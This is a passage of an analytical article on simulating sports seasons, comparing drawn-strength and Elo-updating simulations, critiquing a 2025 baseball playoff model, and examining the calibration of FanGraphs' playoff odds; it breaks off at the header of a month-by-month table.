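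Injury records suggest a similar size for baseball. Baseball Prospectus' *Dissecting the Injury Bug 2025* used preseason forecasts for the missing players to estimate how many wins each team lost to injuries. The totals ranged from 1.7 wins for the White Sox to 12.4 for the Houston Astros, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 3 wins across the league, or about .02 in winning percentage. A simulation needs to include these differences between teams, because the average loss to injury affects every team and changes the standings little.

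Trades are harder to represent with a random draw because they depend on the standings. FanGraphs' *ZiPSing Up the Trade Deadline* (2025) compared each team's playoff chances at the end of July with its chances had the previous two weeks' trades not happened. The trades raised the San Diego Padres from 75.9% to 88.1%, partly because the San Francisco Giants gave up on the season and sold players. The Cleveland Guardians fell from 26.4% to 20.8%. For 21 of the 30 teams, the difference was about 2 percentage points or less. Because losing teams tend to sell to contenders, a team that starts well is a little more likely to add players later. A symmetrical draw leaves this out, which makes its probabilities slightly too cautious.

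### Other drawn-strength simulations

Basketball analysts adopted the same correction. Inpredictable's *Playoff Seed Projections* (2013) adds a random error to each team's rating before each of its 10,000 NBA simulations, to allow for trades, injuries and coaching. It warns that the projection would otherwise be overconfident. The size of the error is based on how much ratings moved on average in past seasons, which probably includes some correction of earlier misjudgements as well as real change. Forecasts that use this correction can still differ. *Playoff Seed Projections* gave the Toronto Raptors a 9% chance of making the playoffs, while John Hollinger's simulation at ESPN, which made a similar adjustment, gave them 20%.

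In *Ten Thousand 2010s*, written for the statistics site Basketball-Reference, Paine (2009) simulated the coming NBA season 10,000 times. He rated teams in points per game above or below average and predicted each rating from earlier seasons. Before each simulated season, he drew every team's rating from a normal distribution centered on the prediction, with a standard deviation of 3.08 points. The Boston Celtics' predicted rating was 5.26, so in about two-thirds of the simulated seasons the rating he drew for them was between 2.18 and 8.34.

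Paine's 3.08 also seems to count some luck twice, since it reflects how far past predictions missed full-season ratings, but the effect is much smaller than in Davenport's case. Inpredictable's formula for converting point spreads into win probabilities implies that luck has a standard deviation of about 12 points in a single game, or 1.3 points when averaged over 82 games. Removing it lowers 3.08 only to about 2.8. Even so, some of Paine's simulated seasons look implausible. Teams finished 82–0 on 88 occasions, and one reader blamed the shape of the normal curve, arguing that very good teams are more likely to fall back towards the average than to improve further.

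The projection system ZiPS simulates seasons using individual players instead of whole teams. It picks each player's performance from a range of possibilities, applies random injuries and fills the gaps with the next players available. According to FanGraphs' *The Official (And Hopefully Not Too Regretful) 2025 ZiPS Projections* (2025), this produces a million rosters for each team, each with its own winning percentage. Injuries can therefore hurt a team with poor reserves more than one with good reserves, an effect that a single t for the whole league can't reproduce.

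The published ZiPS win totals imply the width of its draw. In the 2026 projections, the gap between a team's 20th and 80th percentiles averages 15.7 wins. Luck alone would produce a gap of about 10.7. The difference corresponds to a t of about .042, compared with .055 for someone who knows nothing about the teams.

On Opening Day, this simulation gave the Los Angeles Dodgers a 93.1% chance of making the playoffs. FanGraphs' main odds, which use a single winning percentage for each team, had put them at 99.1% before spring training. Widening the range of the Dodgers' final records to match ZiPS would lower the 99.1% to about 96% or 97%. The rest of the gap probably comes from different player forecasts.

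## Simulations that update team ratings as they go

One way to allow for uncertainty about team strength is to draw a new strength for each team before every simulated season. Many forecasters instead allow for it by starting every simulated season from the same ratings and updating a team's rating after each simulated game, as they would after a real one. Modellers call this a hot simulation. In a cold simulation, simulated results don't affect the ratings. *Blowing Hot and Cold About Simulations*, from the Australian rules football forecasting site Matter of Stats, mentions how little anyone has written about the choice between the two.

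In most hot simulations, updating the team ratings makes playoff probabilities less extreme. But a lucky win also makes the next win more likely, and Cha suspected that this compounding had made his own model overconfident.

### The Elo rule

Most hot simulations use some version of Elo, a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. An average team has a rating of about 1500. If D is the first team's rating minus the second's, the first team's chance of winning is

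P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with 10^(rating/400) as each team's score. After the game, the first team's rating changes by

K × (result − P)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The second team's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant K controls how far one game moves the ratings.

Suppose a football team rated 1600 plays a team rated 1500, and K is 20. The favourite has a 64.0% chance of winning. It gains 7.2 points if it wins and loses 12.8 if it loses, so its chance against another 1500 team becomes 65.0% or 62.3%. The average of those two figures, weighted by how likely each is, is 64.0%, the same as before the game.

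The right K depends on the sport. Nate Silver used 20 for football in his original account of the ratings, reprinted in Paine (2015), *NFL Elo Ratings Are Back!*. He used 4 for baseball, where one game is much weaker evidence of a team's strength, and Paine uses 6 for hockey. If K is too high, ratings swing back and forth, and a team whose rating has just risen tends to fall. If K is too low, ratings lag behind the teams' actual strength, so a team whose rating has just risen tends to keep rising.

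Paine's hockey forecasts run hot, meaning that they update team ratings during each simulated season. So does nflseedR, a free package for simulating National Football League seasons, which updates Elo ratings after each simulated week. In *Simulating NFL seasons using nflseedR 2.0*, Carl and Sharpe used it to simulate the 2024 season 50,000 times, with starting ratings from preseason betting lines. No team's playoff probability was above 75% or below 14%. Silver's current site, Silver Bulletin, runs hot simulations for American football, college basketball tournaments and the soccer World Cup. In *2026 : Simulating the Final Ladder Before Round 0* (2026), Matter of Stats simulated a million Australian seasons using the hot method it had adopted three years earlier.

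The football model, ELWAY, changes more than ratings within a run. According to Silver Bulletin's *How our ELWAY forecasts work*, each team has an offensive and a defensive rating, in points, and simulated performances move both. Unlike in Elo, both teams can gain from the same game, since efficient offence on both sides suggests that both are good. The program also simulates quarterback injuries, giving the starter a 1.25% to 4.5% chance per game of missing at least one future start. Simulated teams bench quarterbacks more often after losses and poor performances, and those with losing records are much more likely to fire their coaches. A new coach lowers the team's expected performance for about ten games.

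### Why updating usually makes probabilities less extreme

Silver's account gives a test for any updating rule. If the Dallas Cowboys have a rating of 1550 before a game, their average rating after it should also be 1550. If that average would be 1575, their rating before the game should have been higher. Plain Elo passes this test in a simulation whatever the value of K, because the program generates the results from the ratings. A favourite wins more often than it loses, but a loss lowers its rating by more than a win raises it.

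Updating therefore doesn't raise a strong team's expected rating, but it makes the results of different games depend on each other. An early win in a run slightly improves a team's chances in every later game of that run, and an early loss slightly reduces them. This widens the range of final records, as drawing team strength at random does.

If the team that started 14–6 begins the simulation at its shrunk strength of .539 and plays only average opponents, with K at 4, a win rather than a loss raises its chance of winning the next game by about .006. Over 142 games, these changes increase the standard deviation of its remaining wins from 5.9 to about 8.5. Its chance of reaching 87 wins falls from 75% to about 68%, close to the 67% that came from drawing its strength at random. A weak team's chance rises because the wider spread includes more unusually good seasons.

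A smaller effect works in the same direction. In Matter of Stats' *2024 : Simulating the Final Ladder Before Round 0* (2024), teams' simulated ratings spread out evenly above and below their starting values. A team rated 10 points better than its opponent wins about 61% of the time. If it loses that advantage, its chance of winning falls by 11 percentage points, but if it gains another 10 rating points, its chance rises by only a little over 10 percentage points. As ratings spread out, a favourite's average chance of winning a game therefore drifts slightly towards 50%.

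### Updating and drawing give the same answer

If the updates are the right size, a hot simulation, which updates team ratings as it goes, gives exactly the same probabilities as drawing each team's strength from the posterior once per simulated season.

Shrinkage with k = 83 gives the 14–6 team 55.5 wins in 103 games, including the added ones, for a strength of .5388. By the chain rule of probability, its chance of winning the next two games is its chance of winning the first times its chance of winning the second if it wins the first. Winning the first would bring its record to 56.5 wins in 104 games and its strength to .5433, so its chance of winning both is .5388 × .5433 = .2927.

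Now draw the strength instead. A team of known strength s wins both games with probability s². The average of s² over the posterior is the square of its mean plus its variance, or .5388² + .0489², which is also .2927. The other outcomes match too:

| Next two games | Fixed at .5388 | Updated after the first game | Drawn once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins both | 29.0% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Wins one | 49.7% | 49.2% | 49.2% |
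| Loses both | 21.3% | 21.5% | 21.5% |

(The match is exact if the plausible strengths follow a beta distribution, which is very close to a bell curve here.)

The differences from the fixed version are tiny after two games, but the same multiplication extends through the rest of the schedule, and by the end they are large. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, build a general method on this equivalence, which Joseph Doob proved in 1949. In one example, they start with ten observations that give an estimated mean of 1.84. They then simulate 1,000 more, updating the estimate after each one, and repeat the process many times. Each run settles on a different mean, and the spread of those means closely matches the posterior.

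The equivalence depends on the size of the updates. For the 14–6 team, winning the first simulated game should leave the estimated strength 1/104, or about .010, higher than losing it would. By the last game of the season, the difference should be only .004. Elo with K at 4 uses about .006 throughout. FanGraphs compared Elo to shrinkage by simulating 10,000 teams that all started with average ratings. After 162 games, the teams that Elo rated above average had a mean estimated strength of .535 and a true mean of .540, so Elo was still too cautious. After 1,000 games, the figures were .553 and .543, so it was too extreme. The newer college basketball ratings described in Silver Bulletin's *Introducing COOPER* (2026) come closer to the ideal pattern, because K starts at up to twice its normal value and falls until about a team's 15th game.

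### The objection that simulated results contain no information

Many modellers reject hot simulation on principle. Matter of Stats' *Simulating the Finalists for 2016 After Round 14* (2016) gives the fullest version of their argument. A real upset may show that a team has improved, so it makes sense to change its rating, but a simulated upset comes from a random number and is consistent with the ratings that produced it, so it can't show that they were wrong. The modellers who debated this on Twitter at the time split almost evenly.

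A team's rating of .539 is only the average of a range of plausible strengths. If it were exact, the argument would be correct, because a simulated win would be pure luck and give no reason to change the rating. But because the rating is uncertain, the team is more likely to be strong in the runs where it wins 14 of its next 20 games, so its chance of winning the 21st should be higher in those runs. The simulated games add no knowledge about the real team, and its average strength over all the runs stays the same. Silver Bulletin defends its tournament forecasts this way, arguing that a low seed that beats a much higher one in a simulation was probably better than its rating.

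Matter of Stats later ran both methods for the Australian Football League, where eight of the 18 teams then qualified for the finals. In *2022 : Simulating the Final Ladder Pre-Season* (2022), the cold probabilities were nearer to 0% and 100% and the hot ones nearer to 50%, but the two sets had a correlation above .99. The starting ratings mattered far more than the choice of method. The cold probabilities were slightly closer to a bookmaker's odds for reaching the finals (an average gap of 9.8 percentage points against 10.6), and the hot ones were closer for finishing first (2.9 against 3.8). One season's odds are not enough to show which method is better calibrated.

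The cold version in that comparison added random errors to the ratings, but it drew new errors for every round, and larger ones for later rounds, so it was not a drawn-strength simulation. Errors that are independent from one game to the next cancel out over a season, as luck does, so they don't widen the range of a team's final wins. They only move the win probabilities of distant games towards 50–50. That probably explains why, later the same season, in Matter of Stats' *2022 : Simulating the Final Ladder After Round 13* (2022), teams' expected wins ranged from 2.4 to 15.4 in the hot version and from 3.6 to 15.1 in the cold one.

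### A model that uses the current winning percentage

The simplest hot simulation uses a team's winning percentage as its strength, instead of an Elo rating, and recalculates it after every simulated game, as Cha's program does. If opponents are average, the 14–6 team then behaves like an urn that starts with 14 white balls for its wins and 6 black balls for its losses. For each simulated game, a ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour.

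The first draw is white with probability .700. A win raises the winning percentage to 15/21, or .714, and a loss lowers it to 14/21, or .667. The average is still .700, so this model passes Silver's test too. Its early updates are very large, however. The first simulated game makes a difference of .048, five times what shrinkage would allow, and the games after it matter less and less. Each run settles around its own long-run percentage. Over many runs, those percentages follow a beta distribution with a mean of .700 and a standard deviation of

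√(.7 × .3 / 21) = .10

After the remaining 142 games are simulated, the team's final win total averages 113.4, with a standard deviation of about 15. The team reaches 87 wins in roughly 95% of runs, compared with more than 99.9% when its strength is fixed at .700. Updating therefore makes the forecast less confident. The probability is still 95% because the model starts from the early record without shrinking it, so the wide range of outcomes is centred on 113 wins instead of about 90. In more than 40% of runs, the team wins at least 117 games, which would break the major-league record.

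The remedy is to add balls to the urn before the first draw. With 41.5 more of each colour, the urn starts with 55.5 white and 47.5 black balls, and the chance of 87 wins falls to 67%, the same as shrinkage and drawing gave together. Whelan and Wodon describe an equivalent step for the Bradley–Terry model, in which one common prior works like adding fictitious games against an average team and counting half of them as wins.

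### When compounding does create extremes

A high K widens the range of simulated seasons. *On the Probability of Magnus Carlsen reaching 2900* (2022) estimated that the chess champion had a 4.5% chance of reaching that rating within 200 games under the current rules, and an 18% chance with K raised to 15. A higher K makes unlikely outcomes more common, so it lowers a playoff favourite's probability of qualifying.

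A high K causes overconfidence because it makes ratings overreact to the real games played before the simulation starts. Suppose a baseball system starts every team at 1500 and uses football's K of 20. A 14–6 start, with the wins spread evenly, would raise a team's expected winning percentage to about .59, well above the .539 that shrinkage supports. A cold simulation from there gives the team a 97% chance of reaching 87 wins. A hot simulation with the same K gives a little over 70%, because its excessive updates also spread the final records far too widely. The two errors happen to offset each other for this team, but the simulated seasons are unrealistic, with about one in ten ending with 120 wins or more. A fixed K also limits how accurate ratings can become. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) found that, for small K, the ratings' long-run error grows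 roughly with the square root of K, so raising K from 4 to 20 would more than double it.

An updating rule can also fail Silver's test and raise favourites' ratings on average. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) shows that under plain Elo, each player's win probabilities are correct on average in the long run, although the ratings are typically biased. Favourites' ratings began to rise on average when modellers added the margin of victory to the updating rule.

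Silver wanted big wins to count for more, so he multiplied K by the natural logarithm of the margin plus one. But favourites win by larger margins than underdogs do, so this inflates their ratings. A football team rated 150 points above its opponent is a six-point favourite with a 70% chance of winning. If margins have a standard deviation of 13 points, as nflseedR assumes, the average multiplier is about 2.43 when the favourite wins and 2.06 when it loses. The favourite gains 14.4 rating points for an average win and loses 29.0 for an average loss. If it wins 70% of the time, its rating rises by about 1.5 points per game, when the average change should be zero. Over 17 such games the gains would compound to nearly 30 points and raise its chance of winning from 70% to about 74%. The effect on one simulated season is modest, but the same inflation builds up in the ratings over years of real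 games.

Silver's correction reduces the multiplier when the favourite wins and increases it when the underdog does:

multiplier = ln(margin + 1) × 2.2 / (0.001 × (winner's rating − loser's rating) + 2.2)

In the example, the average win now adds 13.5 points and the average loss subtracts 31.2, which cuts the net gain to about 0.3 points per game. Paine's hockey ratings use the same correction with 2.05 in place of 2.2. The default code in nflseedR includes Silver's version, but it draws the margin from a bell curve in which this favourite wins only 68% of the time. By the same calculation, the favourite loses just under one rating point per game on average, which pulls it slightly towards the middle.

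Silver Bulletin's newer college basketball ratings avoid the problem by comparing the actual margin with the expected margin. A 35-point favourite's rating can now fall after a one-point win, which was impossible under the site's previous system.

Some compounding is real. In ELWAY, weak teams lose more often, so they fire their coaches more often, and the disruption weakens them further. This lowers their playoff chances on average instead of only spreading them out. If the model has the size of the effect right, the more extreme probabilities are justified.

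### Drawing and updating together

Drawing a team's strength from its posterior and updating its rating after every simulated game represent the same uncertainty, so a simulation that does both in full counts it twice. If a program starts the 14–6 team at a drawn rating and then updates that rating as if it were still uncertain, luck contributes about 35 to the variance of the team's remaining wins, the draw about 48, and the updates about another 48. The double counting raises the standard deviation from about 9 wins to 11.5.

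The team's chance of reaching 87 wins falls only from 67% to 64%, because it started not far from 50%. The chances of stronger favourites fall further. A team with a 99% chance in a fixed-strength simulation should have about 93% once uncertainty about its strength is included, and counting that uncertainty twice gives 89%.

A program can still draw a team's strength and change it during the season if the changes represent something else, such as injuries, trades or player development.

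## A 2025 baseball simulation that started after 20 games

Cha's simulation, which gave the San Diego Padres a 90.9% chance after 20 games, recalculates each team's winning percentage after every simulated game. He suspected that this compounded early trends and made his probabilities too extreme. His results are detailed enough to test that explanation, and they suggest the main cause is instead that the model already relies too heavily on 20 games of data before it simulates anything.

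### How the model works

Cha adapted a model that Yang and Swartz, in *A Two-Stage Bayesian Model for Predicting Winners in Major League Baseball*, built for the 2001 season. It compares the two teams in a game using three ratios:

- α is the home team's winning percentage divided by the visitors'.
- β is the same ratio for batting average, the share of at-bats that produce a hit.
- γ compares the starting pitchers' earned run averages (ERAs), the runs charged to a pitcher per nine innings. Lower is better, so the visiting pitcher's figure goes on top.

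The model combines them into one measure of relative strength:

λ = α^r₁ × β^r₂ × γ^r₃

The exponents, which it estimates from past games, control how much each ratio counts. The home team's chance of winning averages λ/(1 + λ).

Suppose a 15–5 team plays a .500 team with equal batting and pitching. Its winning percentage is 1.5 times its opponent's. Yang and Swartz estimated r₁ at 1.23, which makes λ about 1.65 and the team's chance of winning 62%. The urn example would give this team a 75% chance, so the formula already shrinks the record toward .500. Cha estimated his own exponents from newer games, so his figures would differ somewhat.

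The program then draws the actual chance for that game from a beta distribution, a range of values between 0 and 1 that here centres on 62%. A Bernoulli trial, or weighted coin flip, decides the winner. Yang and Swartz added the draw because baseball results had proved hard to model and they wanted extra variation. But unlike Davenport's single draw per simulated season, these draws add nothing to the variation in season totals, because high and low draws in different games cancel over the schedule.

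To estimate the exponents, Cha used only games played between 20 May and 20 August in the 2022 to 2024 seasons. He left out earlier games because batting averages and winning percentages are unstable in the first weeks of a season.

A simulation also needs batting and pitching figures for future games. Yang and Swartz kept each team's current figures for the rest of the season. Cha modeled batting averages as a random walk, in which each game adds a small random change that is equally likely to be up or down, with a standard deviation of .0015. For ERA, he used a Kalman filter, which treats each observed figure as a slowly changing true ability plus noise. He found that the noise was generally much larger than the changes in ability. He then sorted teams into three groups by their ERA over the first 20 games and simulated each team's future ERA using the noise and changes in ability typical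 of its group.

Neither method moves a team back towards the league average once the simulation starts. A random walk's expected future value is its current value, so a team that has hit unusually well for 20 games will, on average, keep hitting that well in the simulation. The Kalman filter can smooth out some early noise, but its forecast stays at the last estimate when there are no new games.

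### What the simulation predicted

Cha simulated the rest of the season 1,000 times. The table shows some of his results beside the records that FanGraphs' *Archive for Power Rankings* lists for 20 April 2025, when teams had played 21 to 24 games. The last column gives final win totals from Davenport's standings, and an asterisk marks teams that made the playoffs.

| Team | Record, 20 April | Average simulated wins | 90% range | Playoff probability | Actual wins |
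|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego Padres | 16–6 | 99.4 | 85.6–112.4 | 90.9% | 90* |
| Tampa Bay Rays | 9–13 | 90.3 | 72.4–107.7 | 72.0% | 77 |
| Los Angeles Dodgers | 16–7 | 88.1 | 74.0–102.0 | 51.5% | 93* |
| Milwaukee Brewers | 12–10 | 81.3 | 66.4–95.8 | 26.3% | 97* |
| Athletics | 10–12 | 77.8 | 62.0–93.0 | 0.0% | 76 |
| Kansas City Royals | 9–14 | 77.7 | 59.8–94.9 | 25.3% | 82 |
| Pittsburgh Pirates | 8–15 | 61.4 | 44.3–79.4 | 1.0% | 71 |
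| Colorado Rockies | 4–17 | 50.2 | 26.3–73.4 | 0.2% | 43 |

Besides compounding, Cha suspected that a heavy penalty for weak starts had made these probabilities too extreme.

### The ranges are about wide enough

Each team's simulated seasons vary widely, so too little spread is not the main problem. Cha's 90% range for the Padres is 27 wins wide. If the team's strength were known exactly, luck in the remaining 142 games would give a range about 19 wins wide. The extra width comes from the recalculated winning percentages and the drifting batting and pitching figures.

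With shrinkage and a drawn strength, a team's range after 20 games would be about 30 wins. The Padres' range is slightly narrower than that, but the average across all 30 teams is 33. The actual win totals of 29 teams fell inside their 90% ranges, compared with an expected 27. The Brewers, who won 97 games, finished outside theirs.

### The averages are too far apart

The average simulated win totals range from 50 to 99, with a standard deviation of 11.7, slightly higher than the 11.5 of the real 2025 totals. Forecasts should vary less than results, because final records include luck that nobody can predict in April. Even with exact knowledge of every team's strength after 20 games, forecasts would have had a standard deviation of about 10 wins. With only the 20 April records to go on, the shrinkage formula gives a standard deviation of about 6.5.

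Professional forecasters are cautious in this way. Birnbaum observed in 2016 that they predict close to 81 wins for every team, even though guessing exactly 81 for every team misses by about 11 wins in most years.

The simulated seasons are more unequal than the real one. Each combines the differences between teams' average wins with the variation around those averages, giving a standard deviation of about 15.5 wins, similar to the unusually unequal 2019 season.

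Teams' final records were also less extreme than the forecasts. On average, a team finished 78% as far from 81 wins as Cha's simulation predicted. Without the Rockies, whose 119 losses were extreme even by the standards of his forecasts, the figure is 64%.

For the Padres, the average matters much more than the width of the range. They were 15–5 after 20 games, and the shrinkage formula gives them an average of 93 wins instead of Cha's 99. If 87 wins are again enough to qualify, a bell curve with Cha's average and range gives them a 94% chance, close to his 90.9%. Moving the average to 93 lowers the chance to 78%, while widening the range to the recommended 30 wins instead lowers it only to 92%.

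### Why the model overreacts to 20 games

Across the 30 teams, Cha's forecasts have teams keeping about 40% of the gap between their early record and .500 over the rest of the season. The shrinkage formula gives about 20%. A figure near 40% would be reasonable if teams were about as unequal as they were in 2019, but it is too high for a season with an average spread between teams.

The choice of training games probably explains much of the excess. They ran from late May, when a team has played about 50 games, to 20 August, when it has played about 125. Halfway through that period, a team's record should get roughly half the weight in an estimate of its strength, but after 20 games it should get only a fifth. A model trained on midseason games weights a 20-game record as if it were a midseason one, even though luck affects it far more. Cha acknowledged that the training period made the model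 less suitable for early games, but he didn't connect this with the extreme probabilities.

The same error occurs in medicine when doctors apply a prediction model to less precise measurements than its makers used. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated the effect and measured it with the calibration slope, which is 1 when forecasts are as spread out as they should be and below 1 when they are too extreme. In a model with one input, the slope fell to about 0.4 when random errors were larger in use than in training, but stayed at 1 when they were the same size in both. Noisy data therefore doesn't make a model overconfident if the model learned from equally noisy data.

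Yang and Swartz also excluded early games, but their first forecast for the rest of the 2001 season started on 30 May. Its typical error was about 8.8 wins, compared with 11.6 for assuming that every team would keep its current winning percentage. Even that late in the season, a version that used only batting and pitching did better, with an error of 7.9. This is what one would expect if the model gave early records too much weight, but the comparison covers one season, and Yang and Swartz didn't consider it definitive.

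Batting and pitching figures can mislead too. The Pirates started 8–12, a pace of 65 wins, but Cha's simulation gave them an average of only 61. The Rays had a losing record but were given a 72.0% chance of making the playoffs. Their batting and pitching figures, the only other inputs, must account for most of that. With Yang and Swartz's exponent, starting pitchers with a 3.20 ERA against opponents at 4.00 would raise an otherwise average team's chance of winning a game to 56.5%, or about 92 wins over a full season. FanGraphs gave the Rays a 25.7% playoff chance on 20 April, and they finished with 77 wins.

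### How well Cha's explanation holds up

Cha was right that the model penalises weak starts heavily. It divides one team's winning percentage by the other's, which treats good and bad records differently. A .750 team has 1.5 times the winning percentage of a .500 opponent, while a .250 team has half. With an exponent of 1.23, the .750 team has a 62% chance of winning, 12 points above even, and the .250 team has a 30% chance, 20 points below. Log5 would put the two teams equally far from even.

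In the forecasts, the four teams with the worst records on 20 April kept about 58% of their distance from .500 over the rest of the season, compared with about 30% for the five teams with the best records.

The evidence for compounding is weaker. A lucky win does make later wins more likely within a simulated season, but on average the updating pulls strong teams back. A 15–5 team that wins 62% of its next games has a falling winning percentage, which lowers its chance in the games after that. If the model kept using the original .750, the team would average about 103 wins against average opponents. With updating, it averages about 96. The rule therefore fails Silver's test, which requires a team's expected rating to stay the same after a simulated game, but it fails in the cautious direction. (These figures again use an exponent of 1.23 and assume equal batting and pitching.)

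Removing the updates would probably have made Cha's forecasts more extreme. Training the model on games from the first weeks of past seasons would be a better remedy, because the model would learn how little those early figures predict.

### The Athletics' missing chance

The Athletics average 77.8 wins and have a 0.0% playoff probability. The Royals, in the same league, average 77.7 wins and have a 25.3% probability. Cha attributed such mismatches to the structure of the league, which is reasonable for most teams because a team in a weaker division or league needs fewer wins to qualify. But the Athletics never qualified, even though they won about 93 games or more in 5% of the simulated seasons.

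The other 14 American League teams' chances add up to exactly 600%, which accounts for all six playoff places, so the program apparently filled them every time without considering the Athletics. Judging from the published figures, this looks like a coding error. One possible cause is a list of teams based on older data, since the team dropped "Oakland" from its name after the 2024 season and its usual abbreviation changed from OAK to ATH.

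The 30 averages also add up to 2,433 wins, but a full season has only 2,430 games. Rounding could explain at most about half of the difference.

Judging by the Royals, the Athletics should have had a chance of about 24%. Their missing share went to the other American League teams, whose chances rose by less than 2 percentage points on average. The fault therefore explains little of the other teams' extreme probabilities. It doesn't explain the Padres' 90.9% at all, since they play in the National League.

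### Scoring the forecasts against the 2025 season

Despite these problems, Cha's playoff probabilities did well in 2025. The table compares their Brier score with those of several other forecasts (lower is better). Both sets of odds for 30 April come from FanGraphs' *Fun With Playoff Odds Modeling*, and one is adjusted to give more weight to a team's results when they contradict its projections. The last column shows how the scores would have changed if the New York Mets had won the tiebreaker that sent the Cincinnati Reds to the playoffs.

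| Forecast | Brier score | Score if the Mets had qualified instead |
|---|---|---|
| 40% for every team | .240 | .240 |
| Cha, after 20 games | .175 | .142 |
| FanGraphs, 20 April | .182 | .139 |
| FanGraphs, 30 April | .192 | .142 |
| FanGraphs, 30 April, adjusted | .178 | .136 |

Cha's forecast has the best actual score, but the forecasts were made on different dates. By 30 April, teams had played about ten more games than his simulation used, which should have helped FanGraphs. FanGraphs' odds for 20 April are a fairer comparison, and their score is only .007 worse than his. FanGraphs' score also varied, from .182 on 20 April to .198 on 27 April and .182 again on 4 May.

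The coding fault slightly helped Cha's score. The Athletics missed the playoffs, so the 0.0% forecast for them was scored as perfect. Giving them 24% and lowering the other American League teams' chances to compensate would raise his total to about .177.

If the Mets had won the tiebreaker, FanGraphs' 20 April odds would have beaten Cha's. Every forecast except the flat 40% would have improved, because all of them favoured the Mets over the Reds, but FanGraphs would have gained more because it had given the Reds only 14.7%. The result of one tie is very weak evidence of which forecasting method is better.

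The .007 difference in the overall scores is uncertain because the gap between the two forecasts varies so much from team to team. Cha did much better than FanGraphs on the Atlanta Braves, who missed the playoffs after he gave them a 7.3% chance and FanGraphs gave them 63.9%, but much worse on the Rays and the Seattle Mariners. This variation gives the difference a standard error of about .03, so it would take roughly 70 seasons to establish that a difference so small was real.

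One season is also too little data to show the overconfidence in Cha's probabilities. If they had all been exactly right, his expected score would have been about .158, with a standard deviation of .03, so his actual score of .175 is well within the normal range. He gave seven teams more than a 70% chance of making the playoffs. Those probabilities imply between five and six qualifiers, and five of the teams qualified. The six teams he gave chances between 0.2% and 7.3% all missed.

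Win totals provide more information than a yes-or-no result, but in 2025 they don't clearly show which method was more accurate. Cha's averages had a typical error of 7.5 wins, and so did the shrinkage formula applied to the records as of 20 April. The formula's largest error was for the Rockies, because it didn't account for their weakness before the season. It projected 66 wins for them, and they won 43. Without the Rockies, the formula's typical error falls to 6.3 wins, while Cha's stays at 7.5.

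## What the record of published playoff odds shows

FanGraphs has calculated its odds in much the same way since 2014, so analysts can test them over multiple seasons. Ben Clemens concluded in 2021 that the odds worked and were especially useful early in the year, but in 2025 he found them overconfident in March and April. The two studies differed most in how he scored the forecasts.

### Building a calibration table

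A calibration table sorts forecasts into ranges, called bins, such as 90% to 95%. For each bin, it lists the average forecast and the share of teams in that bin that qualified. If the forecasts are calibrated, the two figures differ only by chance. Plotting one against the other gives a reliability diagram.

Wide bins combine forecasts that differ, while narrow bins contain so few forecasts that chance dominates the results. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that the diagram can mislead when some bins are nearly empty. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) adds consistency bars, which show how far a calibrated forecaster's results would stray by luck. If a bin contains 14 teams and each has a 95% chance, between 12 and 14 of them will qualify about 97% of the time, so 11 would be surprising but could still happen by luck.

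### Seven seasons, all dates together

For FanGraphs' *How Well Do Our Playoff Odds Work?* (2021), Clemens took the odds for every team on every day from 2014 to 2020, about 40,000 forecasts, and sorted them into bins five points wide. These are some of the rows:

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Average forecast | Share that qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 15,975 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 5–10% | 2,201 | 7.4% | 11.5% |
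| 10–15% | 1,694 | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| 50–55% | 730 | 52.5% | 46.8% |
| 70–75% | 635 | 72.5% | 75.3% |
| 90–95% | 1,211 | 92.7% | 89.5% |
| 95% to just under 100% | 3,374 | 98.6% | 99.3% |

The published odds closely match how often teams qualified. Teams given a 5% to 15% chance qualified somewhat more often than forecast, and those given 90% to 95% somewhat less often, a pattern of mild overconfidence. Teams above 95%, however, qualified more often than forecast. Clemens noticed the discrepancies but considered them marginal, and he found no clear bias in any part of the range.

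This table wrongly treats a 92% forecast from April and one from September as the same. By September the standings have nearly decided who makes the playoffs, so any reasonable method will be accurate. *Calibrate* (2022), which describes a tool for examining forecasts, points out that overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel out. Even when they don't, many easy late forecasts will hide a few bad early ones.

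The pooled data contain many more forecasts above 90% from late in the season than from its first weeks. In the six full seasons from 2014 to 2019, a total of 14 teams had odds above 90% on Opening Day. If that number held steady through the first 30 days, those days supplied about 420 of the 7,391 forecasts above 90%, or 6%.

Forecasts made during games also need to be assessed separately at different stages. *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (2020) found that one simple model was poorly calibrated early in games and improved towards the end, while ESPN's forecasts were generally good throughout. By contrast, *The Blown Lead Paradox* (2026), which counted each game once at each of 20 fixed points, found the clearest errors late in games, among forecasts close to 0% or 100%.

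### The forecasts on Opening Day

The next day, Clemens published a breakdown by date in FanGraphs' *A Playoff Odds Check Supplement*, which leaves out the shortened 2020 season. Among forecasts from the first 60 days, those below 5% averaged 1.3%, but the teams qualified 3.5% of the time. Teams with odds above 95% qualified 96.6% of the time, compared with 99.3% in the pooled table.

The supplement also has a calibration table for Opening Day alone, with 180 forecasts in 20 bins. Most bins contain fewer than ten teams, so the table here combines them. The expected number of qualifiers is the sum of the teams' forecast chances.

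| Opening Day forecast, 2014–19 | Teams | Expected to qualify | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 79 | 5.6 | 13 |
| 20–50% | 54 | 17.8 | 17 |
| 50–70% | 16 | 9.7 | 4 |
| 70–90% | 17 | 13.7 | 15 |
| Above 90% | 14 | 13.2 | 11 |

Among teams given little chance, more than twice as many qualified as the odds implied. Three of the 14 strongest favourites missed the playoffs, though the odds implied fewer than one would. Teams given a 50% to 70% chance did worse than those given 20% to 50%, probably in large part through luck, because the groups were small.

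Clemens acknowledged that the odds had been too low for teams given little chance, but he still considered the use of extreme probabilities their main strength, and the scores he used supported that view.

### Month by month

The 2025 study covers 2014 to 2024 and uses the Brier score. Clemens averaged each team's odds by month, so that a team counts once per month instead of 30 times, and dropped the dates after a team had clinched a place or been eliminated. He then compared three FanGraphs modes: projections, season-to-date and coin flip. The last two columns include only cases where the projections and season-to-date odds differed by at least 10 percentage points.

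| Month | Projections | Season-to-date | Coin flip | Projections, modes disagree | Season-to-date, modes disagree |
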